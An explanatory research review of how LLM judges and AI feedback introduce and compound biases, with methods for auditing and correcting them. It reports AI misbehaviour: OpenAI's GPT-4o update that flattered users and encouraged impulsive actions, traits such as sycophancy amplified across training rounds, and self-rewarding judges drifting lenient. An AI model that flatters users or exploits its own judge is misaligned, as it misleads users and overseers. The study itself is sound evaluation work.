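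The largest bias was confined to comments about border control. The models called 45 to 63 percentage points more of these comments hostile than people did, whichever model or prompt Hakimi and colleagues used. They measured this bias in the labels and found that it had a negligible effect on the classifiers' total scores, because few comments were about border control. A classifier that learns these labels well will block much of the criticism of border policy and still score well on a test that covers all topics.

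Three of four types of classifier had a higher macro-F1 when trained on 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2, which cost $28, than on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. The largest gap was 0.771 to 0.726. Much of the advantage came from the number of labels, since with 3,800 from each source the results were about equal on three of the four types.

A judge's instructions can also introduce such local biases. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that natural-looking edits to a judge's rubric left its benchmark results intact but lowered its accuracy in a particular domain by up to 27.9%. The bias persisted in models trained on the resulting preference labels.

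### Why AI feedback often works anyway

AI feedback can improve a model even when the judge is biased, as long as the judge's scores depend more on quality than on the bias. Lee, Phatale and colleagues made the best-known comparison of AI and human feedback in 2023 (*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2024). They trained reward models on either human preferences or those of Google's PaLM 2, used each reward model to train a smaller PaLM 2, and had people judge the results.

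| People's verdicts | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When people compared summaries from a model trained on AI feedback with summaries from one trained on human feedback, they preferred each model's half the time. AI feedback worked even when the judge was no larger than the model in training, and that model's summaries beat the SFT model's 68% of the time. Both kinds of feedback made answers longer, which may have swayed the human raters, but both models still beat the SFT model after Lee and colleagues corrected for length.

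To guard against bias, they also showed the judge each pair in both orders and kept its probabilities in the labels instead of only the winner. The result shows that a language model can replace human raters. But these versions of PaLM 2 had been through instruction tuning but not reinforcement learning, so they didn't test a judge whose verdicts preference fine-tuning may have shifted.

Newer experiments use finished assistants as judges. In *Judging the Judges*, all five judges improved the model's score on the full set of medical questions, where longer answers were allowed, from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339. However, GPT-4o mini graded that test, and it may share some of the judges' biases.

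Qian's first training run, before the essays collapsed to 75 characters, used only 89 pairs and took less than five minutes on a graphics processor. The trained model won 18 of 24 comparisons with the original, lost 2 and tied 4. GLM-5.3-Flash again judged these comparisons, so the wins could partly reflect its preferences, including the one for short essays. The drop in the repetition rate from 0.114 to zero is firmer evidence, because Qian counted repeated phrases with a program. The model's score on MMLU hardly changed.

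## Do the biases grow over repeated rounds of training?

The experiments so far mostly covered a single training run. Developers often use a trained model to write, label or judge the data for its successor, so a bias could grow with every generation. Whether it grows depends mainly on how much of the old bias carries over in each round.

### A simple model of repeated rounds

Suppose a judge prefers long answers, and b is the number of unnecessary words in the trained model's typical answer. Each round adds a words of its own and passes on a share g of the existing excess:

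new b = a + g × b

This is an illustration, and no one has measured whether the bias follows it. If g is below 1, b levels off at a/(1 − g). If g is 1, b grows by the same amount, a, every round, and if g is above 1, each increase is larger than the last. The table assumes that each round adds 20 words and that the first model had no excess.

| Share passed on (g) | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | Eventually |
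|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 39 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 38 | 82 | 130 | 200 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 200 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 20 | 44 | 149 | 519 | No limit |

After two rounds the four cases are still close together, so a short experiment may not reveal which one applies. A g below 1 is also no guarantee of a small bias. At 0.9, the final excess is ten times what a single round adds. (Real biases eventually hit some ceiling, since a judge can't say "yes" more than 100% of the time.)

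### When people still supply some of the labels

Taori and Hashimoto (2022) proved in *Data Feedback Loops* that a bias can stay bounded over any number of rounds. In their setting, people label m new examples each round and the current model labels k more. The developers add both sets to the existing data, then train a new model from scratch.

The proof requires what they call consistent calibration. Take any measure of bias, such as the share of photos labeled "nurse". A training method is consistently calibrated if, on average, this share in the model's labels differs from the share in its training data by at most δ, whatever labels the data contain. This is a condition on how often the model gives each answer, not on its stated confidence. If δ also doesn't rise as the dataset grows, the model's bias never moves further from the original human labels than

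δ × (m + k)/m

The simple model gives the same ceiling. Each new model adds at most δ, so a = δ. The share passed on is the share of new labels that come from the model, so g = k/(m + k). The ceiling is 2δ if the model supplies half the new labels and 5δ if it supplies 80%. If people supply none, g is 1 and there is no ceiling.

A small δ is easiest to get from a model that samples its answers from well-learned probabilities. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photos of female health workers that contain no clue about whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse. Two thirds of the training labels are "nurse". A classifier that always picks the likelier label will label every woman a nurse, which tilts the next dataset further toward "nurse". A model that samples its answers outputs "nurse" two thirds of the time, which keeps the balance the same.

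Their experiments broadly fit this account:

- **Dogs.** Half of the images in one dataset were of dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share that it labeled "dog" had risen by only 0.8 percentage points.
- **Gender.** In photos of certain activities, 70% of the people had the label "female". The first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, and after 16 rounds the figure was 97%. Five times the initial gap of 20 points is 100 points, so the theorem ruled nothing out.
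- **Repetitive text.** GPT-2 completed sentences, often with too many quotation marks. When it sampled its text, the average number rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it used beam search, which looks for the most probable text, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7. That exceeded the predicted ceiling, which Taori and Hashimoto had calculated from the first model's error and which could therefore be too low.

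Post-training that makes a model's probabilities more extreme weakens this protection. If it multiplies the log-odds by 2.5, the factor implied by Anthropic's temperature correction, a model that should say "nurse" 67% of the time says it 85% of the time, even when it samples. If every new model had the same distortion and supplied 80% of the new labels, "nurse" would eventually make up about 93% of the dataset and nearly all of the newest model's labels. A labeler that always gives its most probable verdict would reach these levels sooner.

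The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a large δ doesn't mean a bias must grow. It also covers only models that learn to reproduce their data. In preference fine-tuning, a judge selects some outputs over others, and this selection can push a model beyond anything in the data.

### Seven traits and three kinds of training

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when each model learns from its predecessor's outputs. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They studied seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious faith in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's stock, and misalignment, which they induced with examples of risky financial advice.

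The team fine-tuned a model on a few examples of a trait, then trained a series of successors. GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 100 how strongly each model showed the trait in its answers to 12 questions. A run counted as amplification if a model from the fourth round or later scored at least 15 points higher than the first trained model.

With SFT, each new model normally started from the original model, so a trait could survive only through the training text. Most traits faded or stayed level. One series became much more superstitious when its first model learned from 24 examples, but with 26 examples the trait had almost vanished by the sixth round. Larger datasets preserved traits better, in one case for 20 rounds, but did not strengthen them.

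Roe and colleagues then repeated the SFT runs that had shown amplification, using new random seeds. Amplification recurred in 43 of 170 runs that reused the original first model, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. It recurred in only 1 of 170 runs that also retrained the first model. The second figure may overstate how fragile amplification is, because many of the retrained models never properly picked up the trait.

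The team also trained base models on free-form documents to imitate, on a small scale, pretraining on web text written by earlier models. They tested three traits in four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. Under both methods, the models that amplified a trait usually became less coherent as well, including one superstitious model that came to reply with little except lucky emojis.

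DPO gave different results. In each round, the latest model wrote the preferred answers and the original model wrote the rejected ones, and training continued from the latest model. Roe and colleagues tested four traits in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Bliss and faith in luck grew strongly under a wide range of settings, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. Most of these models stayed coherent, although their sentences became much shorter. When each round restarted from the original model, the traits barely grew. The one exception was with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second round.

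The relation between reward and log-odds may explain why restarting makes such a difference. Let d be the increase in the log-odds of showing the trait from the original model to the latest one. The preference pairs reward the trait in proportion to d. Suppose a short round of DPO adds half of d to the log-odds of whichever model it starts from.

| | Log-odds gap after one round | After four rounds |
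|---|---|---|
| Continue from the latest model | 1.5 × d | 5.1 × d |
| Restart from the original model | 0.5 × d | 0.06 × d |

With the same pairs and the same amount of training, g is 1.5 without restarts and 0.5 with them. More training per round could push g above 1 even with restarts. Perfect optimization would add d/β, which is ten times d when β is 0.1. Restarting therefore helps most when each round is short.

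Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on its own documents, with each round continuing from the latest model, produced no clear amplification. The biases grew reliably only when training also pushed the model away from older outputs.

The experiment's design created that push, because the procedure always marked the latest model's answer as better, without a judge or user comparing the answers. The experiment shows what would happen if users or judges consistently preferred newer outputs, but not whether they do. A judge that penalized a trait would push the other way. Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a trait that could plausibly grow because users may keep rewarding it, but they did not include it among the four traits they tested with DPO.

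### When the model judges its own answers

In self-rewarding training, one model both writes and judges the answers, so every update also changes the judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times on a scale up to 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair for DPO. The resulting model wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

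| | After SFT | After one round of DPO | After two rounds of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The judge improved slightly, although no round added new examples of judging. Over the same period, the answers more than doubled in length. Both can happen because the judge was tested on answers written by people, and a judge can rank those well while still favoring the longer of its own answers.

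In the simple model, each increase is g times the previous one, so the length increases of 460 and 1,000 characters would imply a g of about 2.2. However, the second round of DPO used 75% more preference pairs than the first, which could explain much of the difference, and some of the extra length may have been useful. Yuan and colleagues stopped after that round and left open whether the model would eventually learn to exploit its own judge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* later applied the same loop to reasoning, with the model judging individual steps.

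*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) starts every round from the previous round's model, as the original method does. This is the setup in which Roe and colleagues saw traits grow.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains a model to judge answers as well as write them. The model writes answers and scores them, then acts as a meta-judge by comparing two of its own judgments of the same answer and picking the more accurate one. The winning and losing judgments become another set of preference pairs. The researchers ran four rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained the judge only in the first two.

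The meta-judge became heavily biased after a single round of training. It preferred the judgment with the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63% before the round. When two judgments gave the same score, it preferred whichever came first 88% of the time, up from 48%. No training pair contained a meta-judge's verdict, so these biases must have come from the training on answers and judgments.

The judge itself became more lenient. Over two rounds, its average score for answers from the original Llama model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, although the answers had not improved. The researchers report that the judge became less able to separate good answers from better ones because its scores clustered near the top of the scale. The judge partly offset this by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions called for whole numbers.

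It is less clear whether the judge became more accurate. Its agreement with GPT-4 on 170 pairs of answers rose from 51.5% before the first round to 57.4% after the fourth, but each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. Agreement with human rankings improved at first and then declined.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's win rate on a benchmark that adjusts for length rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for self-rewarding training without the meta-judge. Average length stayed near 2,000 characters because, among answers with similar scores, the method used the shortest as the preferred answer and the longest as the rejected one. Repeated training can therefore limit one bias, in this case toward longer answers, while others grow.

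### What the theoretical guarantees cover

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, proved that a form of self-rewarding training becomes stable. In their version, the model doesn't write a score. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. They track κ, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. A model that is always certain has a κ of 1, and one that always gives its top answer a probability of 25% has a κ of 4. After T rounds,

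κ_T ≤ U + q^T × (κ₀ − U)

where κ₀ is the starting value and U is the level at which κ settles. This has the same form as the simple model, with q in place of g. Since q is below 1, the effect of a poor starting value shrinks every round.

The proof assumes that the model can represent the best solution to each round's training objective, and that its top answer always beats the second-best by some minimum margin. It also assumes that the probability of the top answer never falls below some value c, for any prompt in any round. This last assumption already assumes part of the stability the theorem is meant to explain.

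The size of c matters a great deal because q is roughly 1/(1 + √(nc)), where n is the number of training examples per round. For a one-word verdict with c = 0.5 and n = 5,000, q is about 0.02, and the starting value hardly matters after one round. For an answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, c is less than one in a billion and q is about 0.998, so the guarantee is of almost no practical use.

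Stability also doesn't mean that the model's answers are right or that people would prefer them. A model that is certain of a wrong answer has a perfect κ. Fu and colleagues present the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but the log-odds formula implies that a model's lean toward one answer will grow. With this reward and a β of 1, each fully optimized round doubles the log-odds. A judge that says "yes" 60% of the time would say it 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

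### Two cases at OpenAI

Developers rarely explain how a bias got into a released model, but OpenAI has done so twice. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

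The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but automated tests looked good and the users who tried it early liked it. The trial with early users had the same weakness as the new reward, because both relied on what users liked. Since this was a single update, it shows how much bias one round can add (a in the simple model) but not how much later rounds pass on.

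The other case lasted several generations of models. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and later models mentioned goblins even more. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

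Although the reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose during training by nearly the same proportion in outputs without that personality. OpenAI also found many examples mentioning them in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward makes a habit more common, the model's outputs become training data, and the next round of SFT strengthens the habit.

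OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward may still have been in use, and the increase is not clear evidence that the bias persists once its source is removed. OpenAI gives no figures that separate the reward's effect from that of the reused text.

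## How can a shift be detected?

Detecting a shift in a judge's threshold requires items whose correct verdicts people have already established. The judge labels these items before and after a change, and the auditor compares its errors. OpenAI could track its models' mentions of goblins by counting a word, but a threshold shift leaves no such marker. It is hard to collect enough items of the right kind and to rule out other explanations for a difference in errors.

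### Drawing the gold sample

A gold sample needs enough cases of each kind. If 5% of a forum's posts break the rules, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 50 violations. A judge that catches 40 of them has a hit rate of 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 67% to 89%. Auditors can oversample likely violations, such as posts that users reported, if they weight each post by one over its chance of selection. Checking only the posts that the judge flagged can't measure the hit rate, because that sample leaves out the violations the judge missed.

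The number of items needed depends mostly on how small a change the auditor wants to see. For an 80% chance of detecting a change of size D at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number is

n ≈ 7.85 × V / D²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² and V is the variance of the difference for a single item. If the old and new versions label different harmless posts, V = F₁(1 − F₁) + F₂(1 − F₂), where F₁ and F₂ are their false-alarm rates. If they label the same posts, V = s − D², where s is the share of posts whose label changes.

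| Rise in the false-alarm rate | Harmless posts per version, if each labels different posts | Harmless posts in total, if both label the same ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 12% | 3,840 | 1,170 |
| 10% to 15% | 680 | 275 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 100 |
| 10% to 30% | 60 | 40 |

(The last column assumes that 2% of harmless posts lose their flag while enough others gain one to produce the rise.)

Reusing the same posts means people have to label about 275 harmless posts, instead of two sets of 680, to detect a rise from 10% to 15%. They also have to label violations to detect a change in the hit rate, and the same formula gives the number needed.

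The sample also has to come from the task the judge will do, because a model's threshold on one task may not predict its threshold on another. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* compared 18 models' results on its own test with their results on four outside benchmarks. Sensitivity carried over to three of the four, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.70. The correlations for the threshold were near zero on two benchmarks, 0.19 on another and 0.51 on the last, where three models accounted for most of the correlation.

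The sample used to test a grader should include answers from several models, including the grader itself. On the mental-health conversations in the study by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every other model below the panel's average but itself 0.41 points above it. In an audit that used only other models' answers, it would have looked like a uniformly harsh grader.

### Computing the rates and their intervals

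The auditor uses the labels to compute the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, d′ and c, each with an interval. The Wilson interval is a good choice for the rates because it still works near 0% and 100%. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026), one judge made no false choices in 120 trials, which gives a Wilson interval of 0% to 3.1%. Resampling those 120 results would give an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were certainly zero.

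For d′, the approximate variance is

H(1 − H) / [n₁ φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n₀ φ(z(F))²]

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative items, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. The variance of c is a quarter of the variance of d′, so its interval is half as wide. With 200 items of each kind, a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, d′ is 2.12 ± 0.31 and c is 0.22 ± 0.15.

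It therefore takes four times as many items to detect a change in d′ as to detect an equally large change in c. A small audit can easily find a significant shift in threshold and no significant shift in sensitivity even when both have moved by the same amount. To claim that only the threshold moved, a researcher should show that the interval for the change in d′ excludes any change large enough to matter.

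### Repeating the test on each version

An auditor can run the same items through every checkpoint of an open model, but with a commercial model the best available option is to test each new version before switching to it. If both versions label the same items, the auditor can compute a confidence interval for the difference between their results by repeatedly resampling the items and recomputing both results.

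Everything except the judge model has to stay fixed, including the prompt, the temperature and whether the model reasons before answering. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, turning on reasoning lowered Qwen3.5-27B's threshold for answering "yes" without reliably changing its sensitivity. If a team upgrades its judge and turns on reasoning at the same time, it can't tell which change moved the threshold.

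For graders, this means saving the answers and not generating new ones. *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions, had three judges grade the same saved responses from 14 models. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.1% of the tasks, GPT-OSS 120B 64.3% and GPT-5.5 61.2%. The gap of about 7 points between judges is nearly four times the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, which was 1.8 points. Anyone who changed judges between testing those two models could have reported a large improvement or a decline. (Without gold labels, the figures don't show which judge is closest to the truth.)

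### Anchor items for a judge in use

Suppose a company has a model score its chatbot's answers every day, and the average score falls. The chatbot may have become worse, or the judge may have become stricter. Anchor items, a fixed set of answers with human scores, help to tell which happened. The current judge rescores them repeatedly. Changes in the chatbot can't affect these answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed.

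*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 items in which the judge changed after item 300. In one test, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised average scores by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detection depended heavily on the number of anchors and how often the judge rescored one.

| Anchors | Rescoring | Change detected, chatbot answers | Change detected, summaries |
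|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One per 20 items | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | One per 8 items | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | One per 5 items | 100% | 83% |

Li increased both numbers together, so we can't tell from the results which matters more. The rescoring rate is probably important, since increasing it raised the number of post-change anchor scores from about 45 to 180.

Checking the anchors constantly with an ordinary significance test produces too many false alarms, because each check is another chance for one. When Li repeated a z-test at the 5% level after every new anchor score, the test raised an alarm in 75% of the chatbot streams in which nothing had changed.

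Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has become more lenient. The bettor starts with one unit of money, and each rescored anchor multiplies it by

1 + λ(g − g₀)

where g is the rescaled gap between the judge's score and the human one, g₀ is the average gap at the start, and λ is a stake chosen before seeing the result. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets break even on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often anyone looks. Another series bets that the judge has become harsher. With five quality scores, two directions and a total false-alarm limit of 10%, the alarm sounds when any of the ten series reaches 100 units. It sounded in only 2 of 60 unchanged streams.

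If a company also uses the judge to monitor its chatbot, a harsher judge can trigger the chatbot alarm before the anchor alarm. When Li lowered the judge's scores by about 0.25, a system with 50 anchors wrongly attributed the drop to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and more frequent rescoring, it never did. Waiting longer after a chatbot alarm to see whether the anchor alarm follows also reduces these errors. After a real change to the judge, in which a new prompt told it to be strict, the system made the error in 29 of 120 runs when it waited for 50 items and in 10 when it waited for 300.

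Without anchors, it is hard to tell whether a judge has changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) measured how strongly GPT-4o's verdicts on one kind of task shaped an agent's behavior on another. The effect was strong in all eight runs in May and exactly zero in all eight in June, under the same model name. Liu attributed the difference to a silent update by OpenAI. But the requests had gone through another company's server, and the effect returned when Liu used a different route in late June. A fault in the server or the software could explain this pattern at least as well as two changes to the model. Scoring the same few dozen saved answers in both months would have shown whether GPT-4o's verdicts had changed.

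### Separating a high threshold from a preference for "No"

A judge that rarely answers "Yes" may require strong evidence, or it may be biased toward the word "No". Reversing the question can distinguish the two. Judge B from the forum example had a c of +0.5 when asked "Does this post break the rules?" Suppose we now ask it "Is this post acceptable?", so that "No" means a violation. If Judge B requires strong evidence of a violation, it will flag the same posts as before and c will stay at +0.5. If it is biased toward "No", it will flag too many posts and c will drop to −0.5.

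Most judges will fall somewhere in between. Write t for the threshold on the evidence and b for the preference for "No":

c (original question) = t + b

c (reversed question) = t − b

The average of the two values is then t, and half the difference is b. This assumes the judge understands both questions equally well and favors "No" equally in both.

In October 2026, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* reported this test for 16 models. Each question described a situation, such as a very dry room, and asked whether using a particular tool was a wise choice. A rule scored each action from −3 to +3 by how much closer it brought the situation to normal. A model's threshold was the score at which its fitted rate of "yes" answers crossed 50%. The correct threshold was zero. The reversed versions asked whether using the tool was unwise, a mistake or something to avoid.

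| | Threshold, original question | Threshold on the evidence (t) | Preference for "No" (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +3.37 | +0.32 | +3.04 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.07 | −0.17 | +3.24 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +2.50 | +2.80 | −0.30 |
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.19 | −0.74 |

(Values beyond 3 lie outside the range of the test, so only their sign is reliable.)

The two Qwen models mostly answered "No" to both "wise" and "unwise", while Gemma mostly answered "No" to "wise" and "Yes" to "unwise". On the original question alone, all three look similarly reluctant. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B had a strong preference for "No" and a threshold on the evidence close to zero. The study counts the other twelve models as truly conservative. This is clear for seven of them, but for the other five, either the threshold changed sign under one of the reversed wordings or the answers were too erratic to fit.

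The test only works if the researcher translates each "Yes" or "No" into the correct label. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models 3,394 English questions about legal texts in several forms. One form offered two labels, such as "valid" and "void". Others asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" For most models, "No" was more common in both the agree and disagree forms than the second label was in the first form, and Braun concluded that models favor "No".

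Answering "No" to "Do you disagree?" means accepting the first label, so that answer should be compared with choosing the first label. GPT-4o chose the first label 63% of the time when it saw both labels. It accepted that label 42% of the time when asked whether it agreed and 43% when asked whether it disagreed. A strong preference for "No" would have made the "disagree" figure much higher than the "agree" figure. For the other four models the "disagree" figure was lower, which suggests a preference for "Yes", if anything. The drop from 63% might reflect a higher threshold for accepting a label that the question proposes, or it might occur because the two-label form always listed that label first.

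### A datasheet for judges

Some faults can be detected without human labels. Usami and colleagues propose a Judge Datasheet, a set of tests on comparisons constructed so that the correct result is known. They tried it on three open models that could choose either answer or call a tie.

The simplest test is to give the judge two empty answers or two identical ones. Any preference between them is false, and Usami and colleagues call the rate of these false preferences the dark current, after the signal a light sensor gives in complete darkness. Another test is to show the judge two answers that make the same points in different words, once in each order. A judge that picks the same position both times is reacting to the order, while one that picks the same answer both times is reacting to the wording.

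To measure the judge's sensitivity, the researchers wrote a series of answers, each repeating the previous one and adding one more of five required points. The judge then compared pairs of answers that differed by one or more points.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference between empty or identical answers | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Preference between equally good answers | 100% | 99% | 26% |
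| Same position chosen in both orders | 97% | 53% | 8% |
| Same answer chosen in both orders | 3% | 45% | 0% |
| Steps needed to pick the better answer 75% of the time | 4 | 1 or fewer | 1 or fewer |

Llama and the smaller Qwen hardly ever called a tie between equally good answers, but for different reasons. Llama almost always chose by position, so showing each pair in both orders would expose nearly all of its false preferences. The same check would expose only about half of Qwen's.

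The last part of the datasheet covers how the threshold for a tie changes with the prompt. When Usami and colleagues told the larger Qwen to call a tie whenever answers differed only in wording or style, its false preferences fell from 26% to zero. But when the answers differed by one step, it picked the better one only 50% of the time, down from 94%, and called a tie the rest of the time. With a five-step difference, it was still right in all 20 trials.

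Usami and colleagues conclude that a prompt changes the judge's criterion but not its ability to detect differences. Their figures are consistent with that but don't prove it. If a preference between equal answers counts as a false alarm, d′ is about 2.2 before the prompt change and 2.6 after. The second value could be as low as 1.9, because there were no false alarms in the 120 trials used to estimate it. The answers are also artificial, and real answers rarely differ by exactly one required point.

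### How an audit can mislead

Comparing a base model with its assistant version can make a difference in competence look like a difference in bias. Suppose both have a d′ of 2 and a c of −0.5 when they understand the format, but the base model misunderstands it on 40% of items and answers those at random. The base model's overall hit rate is then 76% and its false-alarm rate 39%, which gives a d′ of 1.0 and a c of −0.2. An auditor would conclude that post-training made the judge more lenient, when it only taught the model to follow the format.

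Each model has to pass a competence check before its measured bias can be interpreted. AlDahoul and Zaki, who studied whether fact-checking models distrust people with lower-status jobs, used three checks. The model had to put at least half of its probability on the words "True" and "False", separate false claims from true ones by at least 0.5 on the z(p) scale, and doubt a poster more if fact-checkers had rated two of the poster's earlier posts false. Five of the 11 models they tried failed at least one check, but all five still produced plausible-looking results. Olmo 3.1 32B put no more than 3% of its probability on the two words after training, and its base version failed the check on earlier posts.

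This kind of check also shows whether a measure is sensitive enough for a finding of "no bias" to be informative. The one-word verdicts of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed with the poster's record of false posts, so they were unlikely to reveal a bias about jobs. The models' ratings from 0 to 100 did change with the record, which made them a better test.

Post-training can also damage a model's competence as a judge. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) gave judges a story and a shuffled copy of it, and asked which was the more creative story. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Zephyr chose the intact story 95% and 88% of the time. Most of the trained versions chose by position instead, and Zephyr's DPO version picked the shuffled text 60% of the time. The word "creative" seems to have caused the problem, because the SFT versions recovered when asked which story was better.

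AlDahoul and Zaki describe two other pitfalls that misled them earlier in their project. One was the way they corrected for post-training making a model's answers more extreme. They multiplied the base model's bias by about 2.5, the factor by which the model's ability to separate true from false claims had grown, and subtracted the result from the final model's bias. For one 7-billion-parameter model, this gave an increase of 0.069 in doubt about lower-status posters. The plain difference was only 0.011, and on new claims it was −0.007. These figures imply that the bias was about −0.04 before training and −0.03 after it, so the model trusted lower-status posters slightly more than higher-status ones both times. The apparent suspicion of lower-status posters came from the multiplication. AlDahoul and Zaki now report the plain difference first.

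The other pitfall is that training changes a model's reaction to almost everything, including details that can't matter. Its reaction to an emoji showing the poster's favorite color moved by up to 0.029, as much as the effect of a job. To allow for this drift, AlDahoul and Zaki included four irrelevant details in each profile: favorite color, star sign, favorite season and pet. Each had four possible values, which they split into two pairs in every possible way, for 12 comparisons in all. They then estimated

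drift² = average of (change)² − average of (standard error)²

with zero as the minimum, and counted a job effect only if the change exceeded 1.96 × √(standard error² + drift²). For OLMo 2 32B, the adjusted interval ran from 0.002 to 0.044, so the effect only just passed. Audits of judges could use the same control by adding irrelevant details, such as the date or a file name, to the answers being graded.

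Totals and averages can also hide a shift. Misses and false alarms can cancel exactly, as in Zephyr's estimate of the share of hateful tweets, and so can changes between versions. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced 3.1 Pro in Li's test, the average correctness score fell by only 0.008, but 30% of the chatbot answers received a different score. An anchor test that tracks only the average would miss most of that change. Auditors should also count how many items changed in each direction, separately for good and bad answers.

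## How can labels and scores be corrected after the fact?

A researcher who knows a judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate can correct its totals with simple algebra. Correcting individual verdicts is harder, and some biases can't be corrected without evidence from outside the judge.

### Correcting a total

Suppose a share v of a set of tweets is truly hateful. A judge labels a share H of the hateful tweets and a share F of the others as hate speech, so the total share it reports is

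p = vH + (1 − v)F

Solving for v gives

v = (p − F) / (H − F)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend it for language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In Kotte's audit, Mistral labeled 75.2% of the tweets as hate speech, with a hit rate of 0.949 and a false-alarm rate of 0.604. The formula gives (0.752 − 0.604) / (0.949 − 0.604), or about 0.43, which is the true rate. This match was guaranteed because the error rates came from the same tweets. In practice, the correction is useful for new tweets that nobody has labeled.

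Zephyr's total of 43% was right only because its errors happened to cancel. If the true share were 10%, its total would be 28%, which the formula corrects to 10% using Zephyr's hit rate of 0.684 and false-alarm rate of 0.239. Uncorrected totals also understate changes. If the true share doubled from 10% to 20%, Zephyr's total would rise only from 28% to 33%.

With more than two labels, the correction uses a table of how often each true label receives each verdict, instead of H and F. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers with six possible ratings and a judge that favored the middle ones. The judge gave a "weak accept" to 312 papers on average, when the right number was 250. The correction reduced the average to 265. Depending on the rating, the corrected counts varied two to five times as much between simulations as the uncorrected ones, because the table has many entries to estimate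 from few labels.

### The price of estimated error rates

H and F are themselves estimates, which makes the corrected share less certain. Its approximate variance is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − v)² F(1 − F)/m₀ + v² H(1 − H)/m₁] / (H − F)²

Here n is the number of items that only the judge labeled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of negative and positive items that people labeled.

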